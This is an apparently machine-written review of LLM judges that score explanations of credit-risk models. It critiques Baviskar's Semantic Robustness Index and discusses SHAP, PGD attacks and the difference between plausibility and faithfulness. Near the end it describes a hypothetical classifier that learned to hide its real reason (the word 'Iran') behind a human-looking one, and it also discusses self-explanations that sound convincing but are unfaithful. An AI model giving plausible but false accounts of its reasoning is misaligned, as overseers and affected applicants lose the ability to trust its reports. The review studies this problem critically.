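# Scoring machine-generated explanations with language models: plausibility, consistency and the Semantic Robustness Index

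## Explanations of model predictions and how a language model scores them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that tries to give reasons for the predictions of models too complex for anyone to read directly. An explanation, also called a rationale, is a text or a set of numbers offered as the reason for a prediction. The model that made the prediction is the explained model. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used a second model, a large language model (LLM), to score explanations. They call an LLM in this role a judge.

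In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) proposed the Semantic Robustness Index for credit-risk models. The index is the average of a language-model judge's score and two numerical measures of how much an explanation changes when someone tampers slightly with the input.

Credit is a natural place to try this because lenders have to give people reasons for their decisions. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, cite two US statutes that set rules for the notices lenders send after an adverse decision, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's chance of default at 60%, compared with 20% for the average applicant. The bank refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

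### Three kinds of explanation

The bank could answer with attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input feature pushed the prediction up or down. For this applicant, existing debt might raise the prediction most (+0.25), followed by income (+0.15) and loan amount (+0.05), while years in current job lower it slightly (−0.05). Adding these four numbers to the average of 0.20 gives the model's prediction of 0.60.

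Few applicants want a list of signed decimals, so the bank might have a language model turn the list into a letter. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an example in which the signs are reversed, so a minus counts against the applicant. An applicant with a credit score of 580 (−0.35), an income of $28,000 (−0.25), $10,000 of debt (−0.15) and a helpful employment record (+0.10) asks about a refusal, and the system replies that the credit score mattered most.

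How accurately an LLM's explanation reflects the feature attributions depends on the LLM's task. Geng and colleagues gave three commercial LLMs the correct ranking of features from two credit models, with strict rules for the output, and the LLMs almost always returned the right top features. When the LLMs had to identify the important features without the ranking, their answers generally matched the real attributions poorly.

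Writing a paragraph from a ranked list of attributions is also harder than copying the list. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model, computed attributions for its predictions and passed the top ones to a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the case they audited, the applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The credit model estimated a 94% chance of default, and the loan amount was by far the largest driver. The generated text left out the loan amount and attributed the risk to age, income and the purpose of the loan, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. One case from one small model doesn't give an error rate, but Pratama and Tseng could detect this mistake only because they had the attributions to compare with the text.

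That check is harder when the bank has no separate credit model and uses a language model to decide. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), a language model receives the loan data in words, makes the prediction and adds a brief justification. Researchers call this a self-explanation, because the model is explaining its own prediction. There is no list of attributions to compare the explanation with unless someone computes one separately, as that study did.

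Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to a reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the prediction. They doubt the faithfulness of self-explanations mainly because a language model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to a record of how it produced the answer. This process tends to produce a coherent account, whether or not it is the true one.

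Doubt about self-explanations can go too far, because they carry some information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could predict an LLM's behaviour better after reading its self-explanations. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, but that one style of prompt made the explanations look more human while making them less faithful. How convincing a self-explanation sounds is therefore a poor guide to how much information it carries.

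### How SHAP divides up a prediction

In credit, attributions very often come from SHAP, a method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

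Cut the bank's model down to two features, debt and income. With neither known, the expected prediction is the average, 0.20. Suppose that knowing only the applicant's debt moves it to 0.40, knowing only the income moves it to 0.30, and knowing both moves it to 0.60. How much of the rise belongs to debt depends on which feature comes first:

| Order in which the features become known | Debt adds | Income adds |
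|---|---|---|
| Debt, then income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Income, then debt | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two orders disagree because the features interact: a large debt is worse on a small income. SHAP takes the average over all orders, and the two averages sum to 0.40, exactly the gap to explain. For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

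where F is the set of all features, S is a set that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other rule of this additive type satisfies three conditions at once: the attributions sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature never loses credit when a change in the model makes it contribute more.

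A credit model cannot run with half its inputs blank, so software fills the gaps with values from other applicants and averages the results. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that there is no clear rule for choosing these baseline values, and that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of features. The model that Pratama and Tseng explained has 17 input columns, so there are 131,072 possible subsets of inputs. Most software therefore samples subsets, although fast exact methods exist for models built from decision trees.

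Attributions can also understate a factor that affects the model through another feature, and more computing does not fix this. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a past default on the applicant's record ranked sixteenth of 17 features. Past defaults matter to that lender, but they feed into an internal loan grade, and the model uses the grade. A letter based on those attributions would describe the model accurately but omit something that counted against the applicant.

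### Measuring how far an explanation moved

Suppose the applicant reapplies with almost identical details. The model again predicts 0.60, but the attribution for debt falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and the attribution for income rises from 0.15 to 0.25, so income now ranks above debt. The attributions for loan amount (0.05) and years in job (−0.05) stay the same. Two standard measures quantify this change.

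Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between them. For lists s and s′,

$$\cos(s,s')=\frac{\sum_j s_j s'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j s_j'^2}}$$

The cosine runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). For the two loan explanations it is 0.08/0.09, or about 0.89. The cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the arrows, so an explanation and a copy of it with every attribution doubled would have a cosine of 1.

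Spearman rank correlation ignores the sizes and compares the order. Rank the d features in each list, take the difference in rank for each feature, and compute

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j (r_j-r'_j)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation also runs from −1 (order reversed) to 1 (same order), and this formula assumes no ties. In the example, two features have each moved by one place, which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. An analyst has to decide whether to rank by signed value or by absolute size, and the choice can change the result a great deal. If every attribution flipped its sign, so that everything that had hurt the applicant now helped, the cosine and the rank correlation on signed values would both be −1, but the rank correlation on absolute sizes would be 1.

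Rank correlation is also imprecise when there are few features. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, another attribution method, which fits a simple linear model around the case being explained. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features. The Spearman correlation on those eight was 0.52, which they could not distinguish from chance with so few points.

The main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to income. The applicant would notice this, but scores of 0.89 and 0.8 make it look like a minor adjustment. A judge that works on the wording might better reflect how much the explanation has changed.

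### Tampering with the input, and what it costs the model

Small changes to an input can be random or chosen to do harm. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way of finding harmful changes, and it assumes an attacker with full access to the model. The attacker computes which way to change each feature to increase the model's error the most, moves every feature a small step that way, and repeats. If a feature moves more than a fixed distance from its true value, the attacker returns it to that limit, a step called projection.

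Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, used ten steps of 0.01 and limited the total change to 0.05, on features rescaled to a common unit. Ten steps could move a feature twice as far as the limit allows, so it may have to be pulled back. For a loan application, the result might be a slightly higher income and a slightly lower debt, with both changes too small for a clerk to question. Baviskar's threat model also rules out changes to fields that an applicant cannot alter, such as date of birth.

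PGD needs a gradient, the slope that gives the direction of each step, and models built from decision trees do not have one. Baviskar's paper on macroeconomic stress estimates it by changing a feature by 0.0001 and recording how the output changes. But a tree model's output moves in jumps, so a change that small will often have no effect, and the attack may then understate what a determined applicant could do.

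Researchers commonly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) to measure how much an attack reduces the model's performance. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen applicant who repaid. If two defaulters score 0.6 and 0.3, and two repayers score 0.4 and 0.1, the model orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

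AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a bank makes decisions at one cut-off, so a change in AUROC, up or down, is only a rough guide to how many decisions change. Pratama and Tseng's combined model reached an AUROC of 0.954, against 0.940 for their best single model. At the chosen cut-offs, the combined model caught six more defaults out of 1,422.

### How a judge scores an explanation

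The obvious way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls human evaluation the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly", and *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) says it is very difficult to reproduce.

Older automatic measures are inexpensive but capture meaning poorly. BLEU, the best known, counts the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text. "Your debt raised your risk" and "your debt lowered your risk" differ by only one word but mean opposite things. "You owe too much for what you earn" means much the same as the first sentence but shares little of its wording. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) noted in *G-EVAL* that BLEU and similar measures correlate rather weakly with human judgments, especially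 on creative tasks, and used GPT-4 as the scorer.

Those 2023 papers mostly concerned chat answers and summaries, but researchers soon applied the method to explanations. *Explingo* (2024) used one language model to turn SHAP values into prose and another to grade the result. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges as standard for open-ended text, and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) lists grading against a predefined rubric among the usual ways to evaluate written explanations.

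Mechanically, a judge is a language model with a carefully written prompt. The prompt opens with instructions: what the text is, who will read it and which quality to assess. A rubric follows, which ties each score to a description. After that comes the material, meaning the explanation itself and whatever else the researcher chooses to include. Last comes the format of the answer, usually a number in a fixed layout that a program can read, often with a line of reasoning before it. For the refused loan it might look like this (an illustration, written for this example):

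> You are reviewing an explanation that a bank plans to send to a loan applicant. Rate how reasonable it would seem to an experienced loan officer.
>
> 5 = every reason bears on credit risk, and together they account for the decision
> 3 = the reasons bear on credit risk but leave the decision partly unexplained
> 1 = the reasons have nothing to do with credit risk, or make no sense
>
> Use 2 and 4 for cases in between. Do not reward length.
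>
> Decision: refused. Predicted chance of default: 60%.
> Explanation: "We refused your application mainly because of your existing debt. Your income also raised the estimated risk, while your years in your current job lowered it slightly."
>
> Give one sentence of reasoning, then a score. Format: {"reason": "...", "score": 1 to 5}

A judge would probably give this letter a 4 or a 5. It would probably give the same score if the model had refused the loan over its size and ignored the debt, because nothing in the prompt shows what the model did. The judge can assess only how the letter sounds unless the prompt also includes the list of attributions to check it against. An explanation can read well and still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations of a game-playing model scored 0.99 for fluency, but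 only 14% of the predictions drawn from them about the model's behaviour came true.

Published prompts differ mostly in their rubrics. *FaithLens* (2025) has the judge rate readability, helpfulness and informativeness separately, each from 1 to 5. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines helpfulness, accuracy and clarity into one score out of 10. A single score is simpler to report, but readers can't tell from it which of the three was lacking.

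Lukassen and colleagues have their judges perform tasks based on a model's forecast of a household's weekly electricity use, such as estimating how far off the forecast is. Each judge always receives the forecast and the input features, and in some conditions also the SHAP values, the model's error statistics or the written explanation. It returns its answer, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason. The judge stands in for a reader, and the researchers compare its accuracy with and without the explanation. This takes more effort than a rubric, but it measures whether the explanation helped the judge do the task, which a clarity rating cannot.

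A judge can score one explanation on its own (pointwise scoring) or pick the better of two (pairwise comparison). Zheng and colleagues noted early that pairwise comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. They also noted that pointwise scoring needs only one judgment per candidate, but its scores tend to drift more when the judge model changes. Judges may also favour whichever text comes first, so *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) runs each pair in both orders and averages the results. A bank monitoring thousands of letters needs pointwise scores, but pairwise comparison would work better for choosing between two letter-writing systems.

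The other choice is whether to give the judge a reference answer to compare against. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to maths questions, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt. Having it reason step by step cut that to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. References also help newer models. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), pointwise scores from 11 open models agreed with human preferences 67.8% of the time without a reference and 73.6% with one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes a reference as a way to reduce variance and discourage judges from rewarding length.

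Language models' scores agree with human judgments to varying degrees. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found moderate agreement with experts on three of four criteria for summaries. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), the scores that three LLM judges gave to self-explanations did not correlate significantly with the results of a user study.

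The reference for a loan explanation could be a loan officer's own account of the refusal, though the officer may not know why the model refused the loan either. The attributions could also serve as the reference, but they have the weaknesses of SHAP. In the Semantic Robustness Index, the judge is given attributions as the two explanations to compare. Baviskar's prompt turns the attributions from before and after the tampering into two short texts of the form "High risk due to", followed by the features and their values, and the judge returns a number from 0 to 1 for how consistent they are. In effect, the first explanation is the reference for the second, so two explanations that are wrong in the same way would score well.

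## The Semantic Robustness Index: definition and published results

Baviskar introduced the Semantic Robustness Index (SRI) in a paper on attacks against credit and fraud models, dated 19 December 2025 ("the robustness paper"). Five days later, Baviskar gave the index a formula in a paper on credit models under macroeconomic stress ("the stress paper"). The two papers use the name for different quantities, so a claim about the SRI means little unless the reader knows which paper it comes from.

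### Two definitions

The explained model in the robustness paper is a small neural network that predicts defaults on an unnamed credit dataset. Baviskar attacked it with PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simpler, single-step attack. A language-model component then wrote explanations for the original and attacked inputs, scored them for "plausibility, stability, and internal consistency", and combined the scores into a number between 0 and 1.

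Baviskar gives no further definition of the index, and no formula, weights or prompt. The index reportedly fell under both attacks, often before AUROC had fallen much, but the paper gives no values for it from before or after the attacks.

Even the verbal description of the index changes within the paper. The methods section lists internal consistency as one of the qualities, while the results section instead lists agreement between the explanations before and after the attack. An explanation can have the second quality without the first. If it counts an applicant's debt against them in one sentence and in their favour in the next, it contradicts itself but agrees perfectly with a later explanation that repeats both sentences.

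The stress paper is more precise:

$$\mathrm{SRI}=\frac{1}{3}\big[\cos(\phi,\phi')+\rho(\phi,\phi')+J\big]$$

Here φ and φ′ are the lists of SHAP attributions before and after the attack, cos is their cosine similarity, ρ is their rank correlation, and J is the judge's score. In the robustness paper, the cosine similarity and rank correlation were separate from the index, but they now make up two thirds of it.

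The formula no longer includes plausibility, and Baviskar does not comment on its removal. The judge now rates only how consistent the two explanations are with each other, so all three terms measure how much the explanation changed. A model that consistently refused loans because of the last digit of the applicant's phone number would score close to 1, whereas under the verbal definition a competent judge would have marked that explanation down as implausible.

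| | Robustness paper | Stress paper |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the definition | Words only | Formula |
| Components | Judge's view of plausibility, stability and internal consistency (or agreement) | Cosine similarity, rank correlation, judge's consistency score |
| Text the judge scores | Explanations from a language model | SHAP values in a fixed sentence |
| Explained model | Neural network | Boosted decision trees |
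| Data | Unnamed credit dataset | Lending Club loans, 2014–2015 |
| Limit on the change to each feature | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| AUROC before the attack | 0.7350 | 1.0000 |
| Published index values | None | 0.90 and 0.68 |

From here on, "the SRI" means the formula.

### From attributions to an alarm

If the attack swaps the values of debt (+0.25) and income (+0.15) in the earlier example of the refused loan, the cosine similarity is 0.89 and the rank correlation is 0.80, as before.

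Next, the software puts each list into Baviskar's sentence template. The judge receives something like "High risk due to: existing debt (+0.25), income (+0.15)" and "High risk due to: income (+0.25), existing debt (+0.15)", and returns a number from 0 to 1. If it returns 0.70, the index is (0.89 + 0.80 + 0.70)/3, or about 0.80.

Baviskar attaches three alarm levels to the result:

- below 0.75, the bank should start enhanced monitoring;
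- below 0.65, it should review the model by hand;
- below 0.50, it should quarantine the model.

At 0.80, the refused loan triggers none of these levels, even though the main reason for the refusal has changed. The index would fall below the first level only if the judge scored the pair below about 0.56.

Baviskar gives one example of the template, which begins "High risk". Baviskar gives no wording for borrowers who repaid their loans, although they make up more than four in five borrowers in the test data. The example breaks off after two features, so it is unclear whether the judge receives the full list of features or only the top ones.

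A more serious gap is the absence of the model's prediction from the example. If the attack moves an applicant's predicted risk from 60% to 20%, a good explanation should change, but if the prediction stays at 60% and the reasons change anyway, something is wrong. A judge given only the two sentences cannot distinguish these cases, and the cosine and the rank correlation do not distinguish them either.

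### The published values

Baviskar computed the SRI on public loan records from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lending platform, and sorted them by the VIX, a measure of how much volatility investors expect in the US stock market. Loans from times when the VIX was below 15 formed the calm group (166,027 loans), and those from times when it was above 20 formed the stress group (100,976 loans). Baviskar discarded the loans in between.

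Baviskar trained two models with the same settings, one for each group, using LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. Baviskar then attacked each model on 2,000 test loans, using ten steps of PGD.

| | Calm | Stress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Judge's score | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| SRI (average of the three) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

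The averages are correct. Baviskar does not explain how the results for 2,000 loans were combined into one column of the table, but each figure is presumably a mean over the test loans or a sample of them.

The stress value of 0.68 is low enough to trigger enhanced monitoring but not manual review, which by the paper's own levels starts when the index falls to 0.65. Baviskar nevertheless lists manual review of high-stakes decisions among the responses that a value of 0.68 would trigger.

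The seemingly large gap of 0.22 is between two models as well as two market conditions. According to the methods section, Baviskar trained the models independently, although the caption to the paper's main diagram describes identical models in both conditions. The stress model was also trained on about 39% fewer loans. Any of these differences could affect how stable the attributions are.

One way to find out how much the results vary between training runs is to retrain the models many times. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) did this with 100 models of credit-card default, each trained from a different random seed, and measured how well their feature rankings agreed. Baviskar mentions multiple runs in connection with the loss of AUROC but publishes only one set of SRI values, with no margin of error, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.22 would remain if the models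 were retrained.

"Stress" is also a strong word for the period, because the US economy grew in both 2014 and 2015. The stress group consists of loans from weeks when investors expected high stock market volatility. Baviskar acknowledges that the VIX captures only one dimension of instability.

### The range is not 0 to 1

The SRI's formula allows values as low as −2/3, although Baviskar states that the index lies between 0 and 1. The judge's score runs from 0 to 1, but the cosine and the rank correlation both run from −1 to 1, so the lowest possible average is (−1 − 1 + 0)/3. The refused loan would get this score if every attribution changed sign and the judge gave the pair a 0.

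This calculation ranks the features by signed value. Baviskar's formula uses "feature importance ranks", which more naturally means ranking by absolute value. With that ranking, flipping every sign leaves the rank correlation at 1 and the index at 0.

The index can still fall well below zero. Suppose four attributions of 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10 become −0.10, −0.11, −0.12 and −0.13. Their order by absolute value is reversed, the cosine is −0.98, and with a 0 from the judge the index is −0.66. When attributions are ranked by absolute value, the index can get arbitrarily close to −2/3 but never reach it.

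Few real explanations will change this drastically, but anyone using the SRI still has to correct the error, and the choice of correction affects the alarms. Treating negative values as zero would not change the published figures. The other usual correction is to rescale the cosine and the rank correlation so that −1 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. The stress components would then be 0.865, 0.82 and 0.67, and the index would be 0.785. This is above 0.75, so the one alarm in the paper would not go off.

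### Three calculations from one pair of lists

All three components were lower under stress than in calm. Baviskar treats this as corroboration, calling it a "convergence of degradation across independent measurement approaches". But the approaches are not independent, because each starts from the same two lists of SHAP values. If the attributions are misleading, perhaps because of the baseline values used to fill in missing features, all three components are misleading too.

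The two sentences shown to the judge give the attributions as numbers, so it is rating a comparison that the cosine and the rank correlation have already made exactly. A language model could produce scores like the ones in the table based only on how far the numbers had moved.

The best argument for including a language model as judge anyway is probably that it also receives the names of the features, which the other two measures don't use. An applicant would hardly notice if the top reason changed from "debt-to-income ratio" to "monthly debt payments", but a change to "length of employment" would give them a different reason. The cosine and the rank correlation treat both changes alike, while a judge could tell them apart.

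The judge makes little difference to the published averages. Averaging only the other two components gives 0.905 instead of 0.897 in calm markets, and 0.685 instead of 0.680 in stressed markets. The judge may make more difference for individual loans, but the paper doesn't compare its scores with the other two measures loan by loan, which would have checked this. Baviskar could also have tested whether the judge's scores change when meaningless labels replace the feature names, but the paper doesn't include that test either.

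### What Baviskar leaves out

Neither paper names the language model that acts as judge or includes human ratings of the explanations to compare with its scores. Neither indicates that Baviskar had the model score the same pair twice. The abstract of the robustness paper describes the pipeline as fully reproducible, but nobody could reproduce the index without knowing the judge, the prompt and the dataset.

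Repeat scoring matters here because the stress result is close to an alarm level. If another judge, or the same judge on another day, had given 0.57 instead of 0.67, the index would have been 0.647 and the bank would have had to review the model by hand.

The alarm levels have no stated basis either. A bank would normally set them by comparing models that later failed with models that didn't, and choosing a cut-off that separates the two groups with a tolerable rate of false alarms. Baviskar reports no such exercise and calls 0.75 a "conceptual threshold". It may be a sensible guess, but two published values, one on each side of 0.75, are too few to tell whether 0.70 or 0.80 would have been better.

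Baviskar acknowledges some of these limitations. The robustness paper notes in its limitations section that the biases of the underlying language model "warrant careful study", and it lists human evaluation as future work. The stress paper calls the results "exploratory governance diagnostics" and describes the SRI as a supplementary signal for picking out cases that a person should review. That description fits the evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with setting an SRI level at which the bank quarantines the model, because that decision shouldn't rest on a supplementary signal.

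### A perfect score on the clean data

Before the attack, both of Baviskar's models reached an AUROC of 1.0000. At the paper's cut-off, the calm model misclassified three of 2,000 loans and the stress model six. Loan repayment is not that easy to predict, so these results cast doubt on everything computed from the models, including the SHAP values.

Baviskar attributes the perfect score to "the high separability of the sampled features in this controlled environment". But features are separable when a model can use them to tell the two groups apart, so this describes the score without explaining it.

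Other researchers who used Lending Club data reported AUROCs well below 1. In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), models that predicted repayment from information available at application scored from 0.689 for a small decision tree to 0.705 for a more flexible model. In *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of 19 public credit datasets, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues got 0.696 with logistic regression and 0.686 with boosted trees on a cleaned Lending Club table of 150,000 loans. Baviskar's own neural network reached 0.7350 on the unnamed dataset in the robustness paper.

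The most likely explanation is leakage, meaning that the model's inputs include information from after the outcome it is meant to predict. Lending Club's public files cover the whole life of each loan, so they include the total the borrower paid back and the money recovered after a default, as well as the columns filled in at application. A model given those later columns can infer the outcome from them. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* allowed the column for total payments, which made accuracies in the high 90s possible.

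*Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) removed 13 Lending Club columns as leaks, including total payment, recoveries, late fees and the date and amount of the last payment. It also removed Lending Club's own grade and interest rate, which some other studies keep because the lender sets them before paying out the loan. *The Challenger* (2025) started preparing the same data by excluding variables with information from after the loan was issued.

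Leaks can be hard to spot by checking one column at a time. In the records of Bondora, a European peer-to-peer lender, Liashkov and colleagues found 31 columns that a lender could not have known when it made the decision. A rule that drops any column with an AUROC above 0.95 would have removed only one of them. The other 30 together predicted default perfectly (AUROC 1.000), compared with an AUROC of 0.768 for the 46 columns that a lender could have known.

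A column that looks harmless can leak the outcome. In a set of US small-business loans, the default rate was 3.6% when the loan's term in months was a multiple of 12 and 87.7% when it wasn't. The term column apparently records how long each loan lasted, and loans that run to the end have round terms.

Baviskar does not list the input features, so leakage remains an inference. A simple test would be to remove every column that the lender fills in after granting the loan, retrain the models, and see whether the AUROC falls to around 0.70.

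### What leakage would do to the explanations

In *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management*, Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues (2021) trained five kinds of model on Lending Club data without removing the payment columns, and every one had an accuracy above 0.99. For their boosted-tree model, the five most important features by SHAP were total payments, loan amount, last payment, interest received and recoveries. They judged the explanations to be "in line with financial logic".

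The explanations are plausible in a way, because people who have repaid their loans have not defaulted, and lenders pursue recoveries only from people who have. SHAP also correctly identified columns that the model relied on. But a bank could not cite repayments or recoveries in a letter to an applicant, because neither has happened when the bank makes its decision. A judge scoring plausibility might well approve of such an explanation, as Hadji Misheva and colleagues did, and the SRI formula does not measure plausibility at all.

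If Baviskar's models had the same columns, the attack would represent someone altering the lender's payment records after the fact, rather than an applicant slightly misstating their income. The SRI would then measure how stable the explanations are under that kind of tampering, and few banks need that measurement.

Leakage would also undermine Baviskar's argument that the difference between calm and stress cannot be due to one prediction task being harder than the other. The argument relies on both models having scored 1.0000 before the attack, but with leaked columns both would score close to 1 even if one task were much harder.

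It might account for part of the gap in the SRI. Total payments, last payment and recoveries carry much the same information, so a model can divide its reliance among them in many ways. Hadji Misheva and colleagues found that SHAP spread the importance over several features, while another standard measure put nearly all of it on recoveries. Two models trained separately could easily use these columns differently, and one model's attributions might be easier to disturb than the other's. This is speculation, but the published results don't rule it out.

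### The regulatory case and later use

Both papers present the index as something regulators want. According to the robustness paper, frameworks "like SR 11-7, EBA [European Banking Authority] Guidelines, and the EU AI Act" increasingly advocate early-warning mechanisms of this kind. Baviskar cites no passage from any of the three, and two have since changed.

SR 11-7 was the 2011 US guidance on how banks should test and monitor their models. The federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is much less strict. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The guidance also excludes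 generative AI, so it would still cover a credit model built with LightGBM but not the language model that judges its explanations. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, so this may change again.

The EU's AI Act is in force, but the duties most relevant to lenders do not apply yet. They concern "high-risk" systems, many of which the Act lists in its Annex III. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor's site, names credit scoring among the uses that may be affected. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in response to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The new starting date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

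A better legal argument for stable explanations is that lenders must give refused applicants a reason. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* makes this argument, citing the two US statutes on adverse decisions, and concludes that lenders need explanations consistent enough to defend. A bank that gives an applicant one main reason in March and another in April, for the same application, will find either reason hard to defend. This is a reason to measure stability, but it doesn't favor any particular formula.

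As of December 2026, no later study appears to have used the SRI, and 0.90 and 0.68 seem to be the only published values.

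## Plausibility: whether an explanation sounds reasonable

Baviskar's first description of the SRI included plausibility, but the later formula does not. The omission weakens the index only if a bank can learn something about its model from a plausibility score.

### What plausibility is and what it isn't

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called for a clear distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) They defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers already used both terms, but Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many confused the two or never said which one they were measuring. They cited Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP as one example of the confusion.

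Jacovi and Goldberg were worried about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. If a court uses a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the judge believes that such an explanation shows how the model reached its prediction, the court may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) defines plausibility as whether the explanation makes sense to the user, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, defines it as whether the explanation matches what people expect. These definitions can give different results. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan mainly because of their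 postcode, and the bank says so in its letter. The letter makes sense in that anyone can understand it, but few people would expect a postcode to decide a loan. It is implausible by the usual standard of whether an explanation seems reasonable.

Plausibility is also different from truth. Suppose the bank gives two missed payments as its reason, but the payments belong to another customer with the same name. The reason is plausible but false, because the applicant did not miss those payments. It is still faithful to what the model did if the model found them in the applicant's record and raised its risk estimate because of them.

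Jacovi and Goldberg point out that some authors use "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility. It helps to distinguish the two. A persuasive explanation changes the reader's mind about whether the prediction is right. An applicant might agree that heavy debt is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan and still think the bank was wrong to refuse this one. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even though its predictions were wrong.

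An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers.

### A reasonable letter with the wrong reason

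Plausibility and faithfulness can occur in any combination:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The model relied on debt, and the bank cites debt | The model relied on postcode, and the bank cites income |
| **Implausible** | The model relied on postcode, and the bank cites postcode | The model relied on debt, and the bank cites the applicant's star sign |

The bank that relies on postcode but cites income is the hardest to catch. Incomes vary between neighbourhoods, so many of the applicants it refuses would have low incomes. A loan officer who checked this applicant's file might well find a low income. The bank's explanation would then sound reasonable, and its claim about the applicant's income would be true, but the bank would have refused the loan because of the postcode.

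Someone reading the letter could not detect the problem without running the model again, once with a higher income and the same postcode, and once with the same income and a different postcode. If only the change of postcode reverses the decision, the letter is unfaithful. Some lenders would have a motive not to run this test, because in segregated cities a postcode can stand in for ethnicity.

Jacovi and Goldberg described a close parallel in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They imagined a two-part system that classifies a film review as positive or negative. The first part selects a few words from the review, and the second makes the prediction from those words alone. Developers have trained the first part to select words as people do when they mark their reasons. In the example, the reviewer is disappointed that a film about the history of Iran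 is so short.

The selecting part has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, but people rarely mark a country's name as a reason. So it classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but selects "disappointed" to pass on as the reason. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, but a user who sees only the selected word would take the result for an innocent mistake. The system learned to hide its real reason, without being programmed to, because its training rewarded reasons that looked human.

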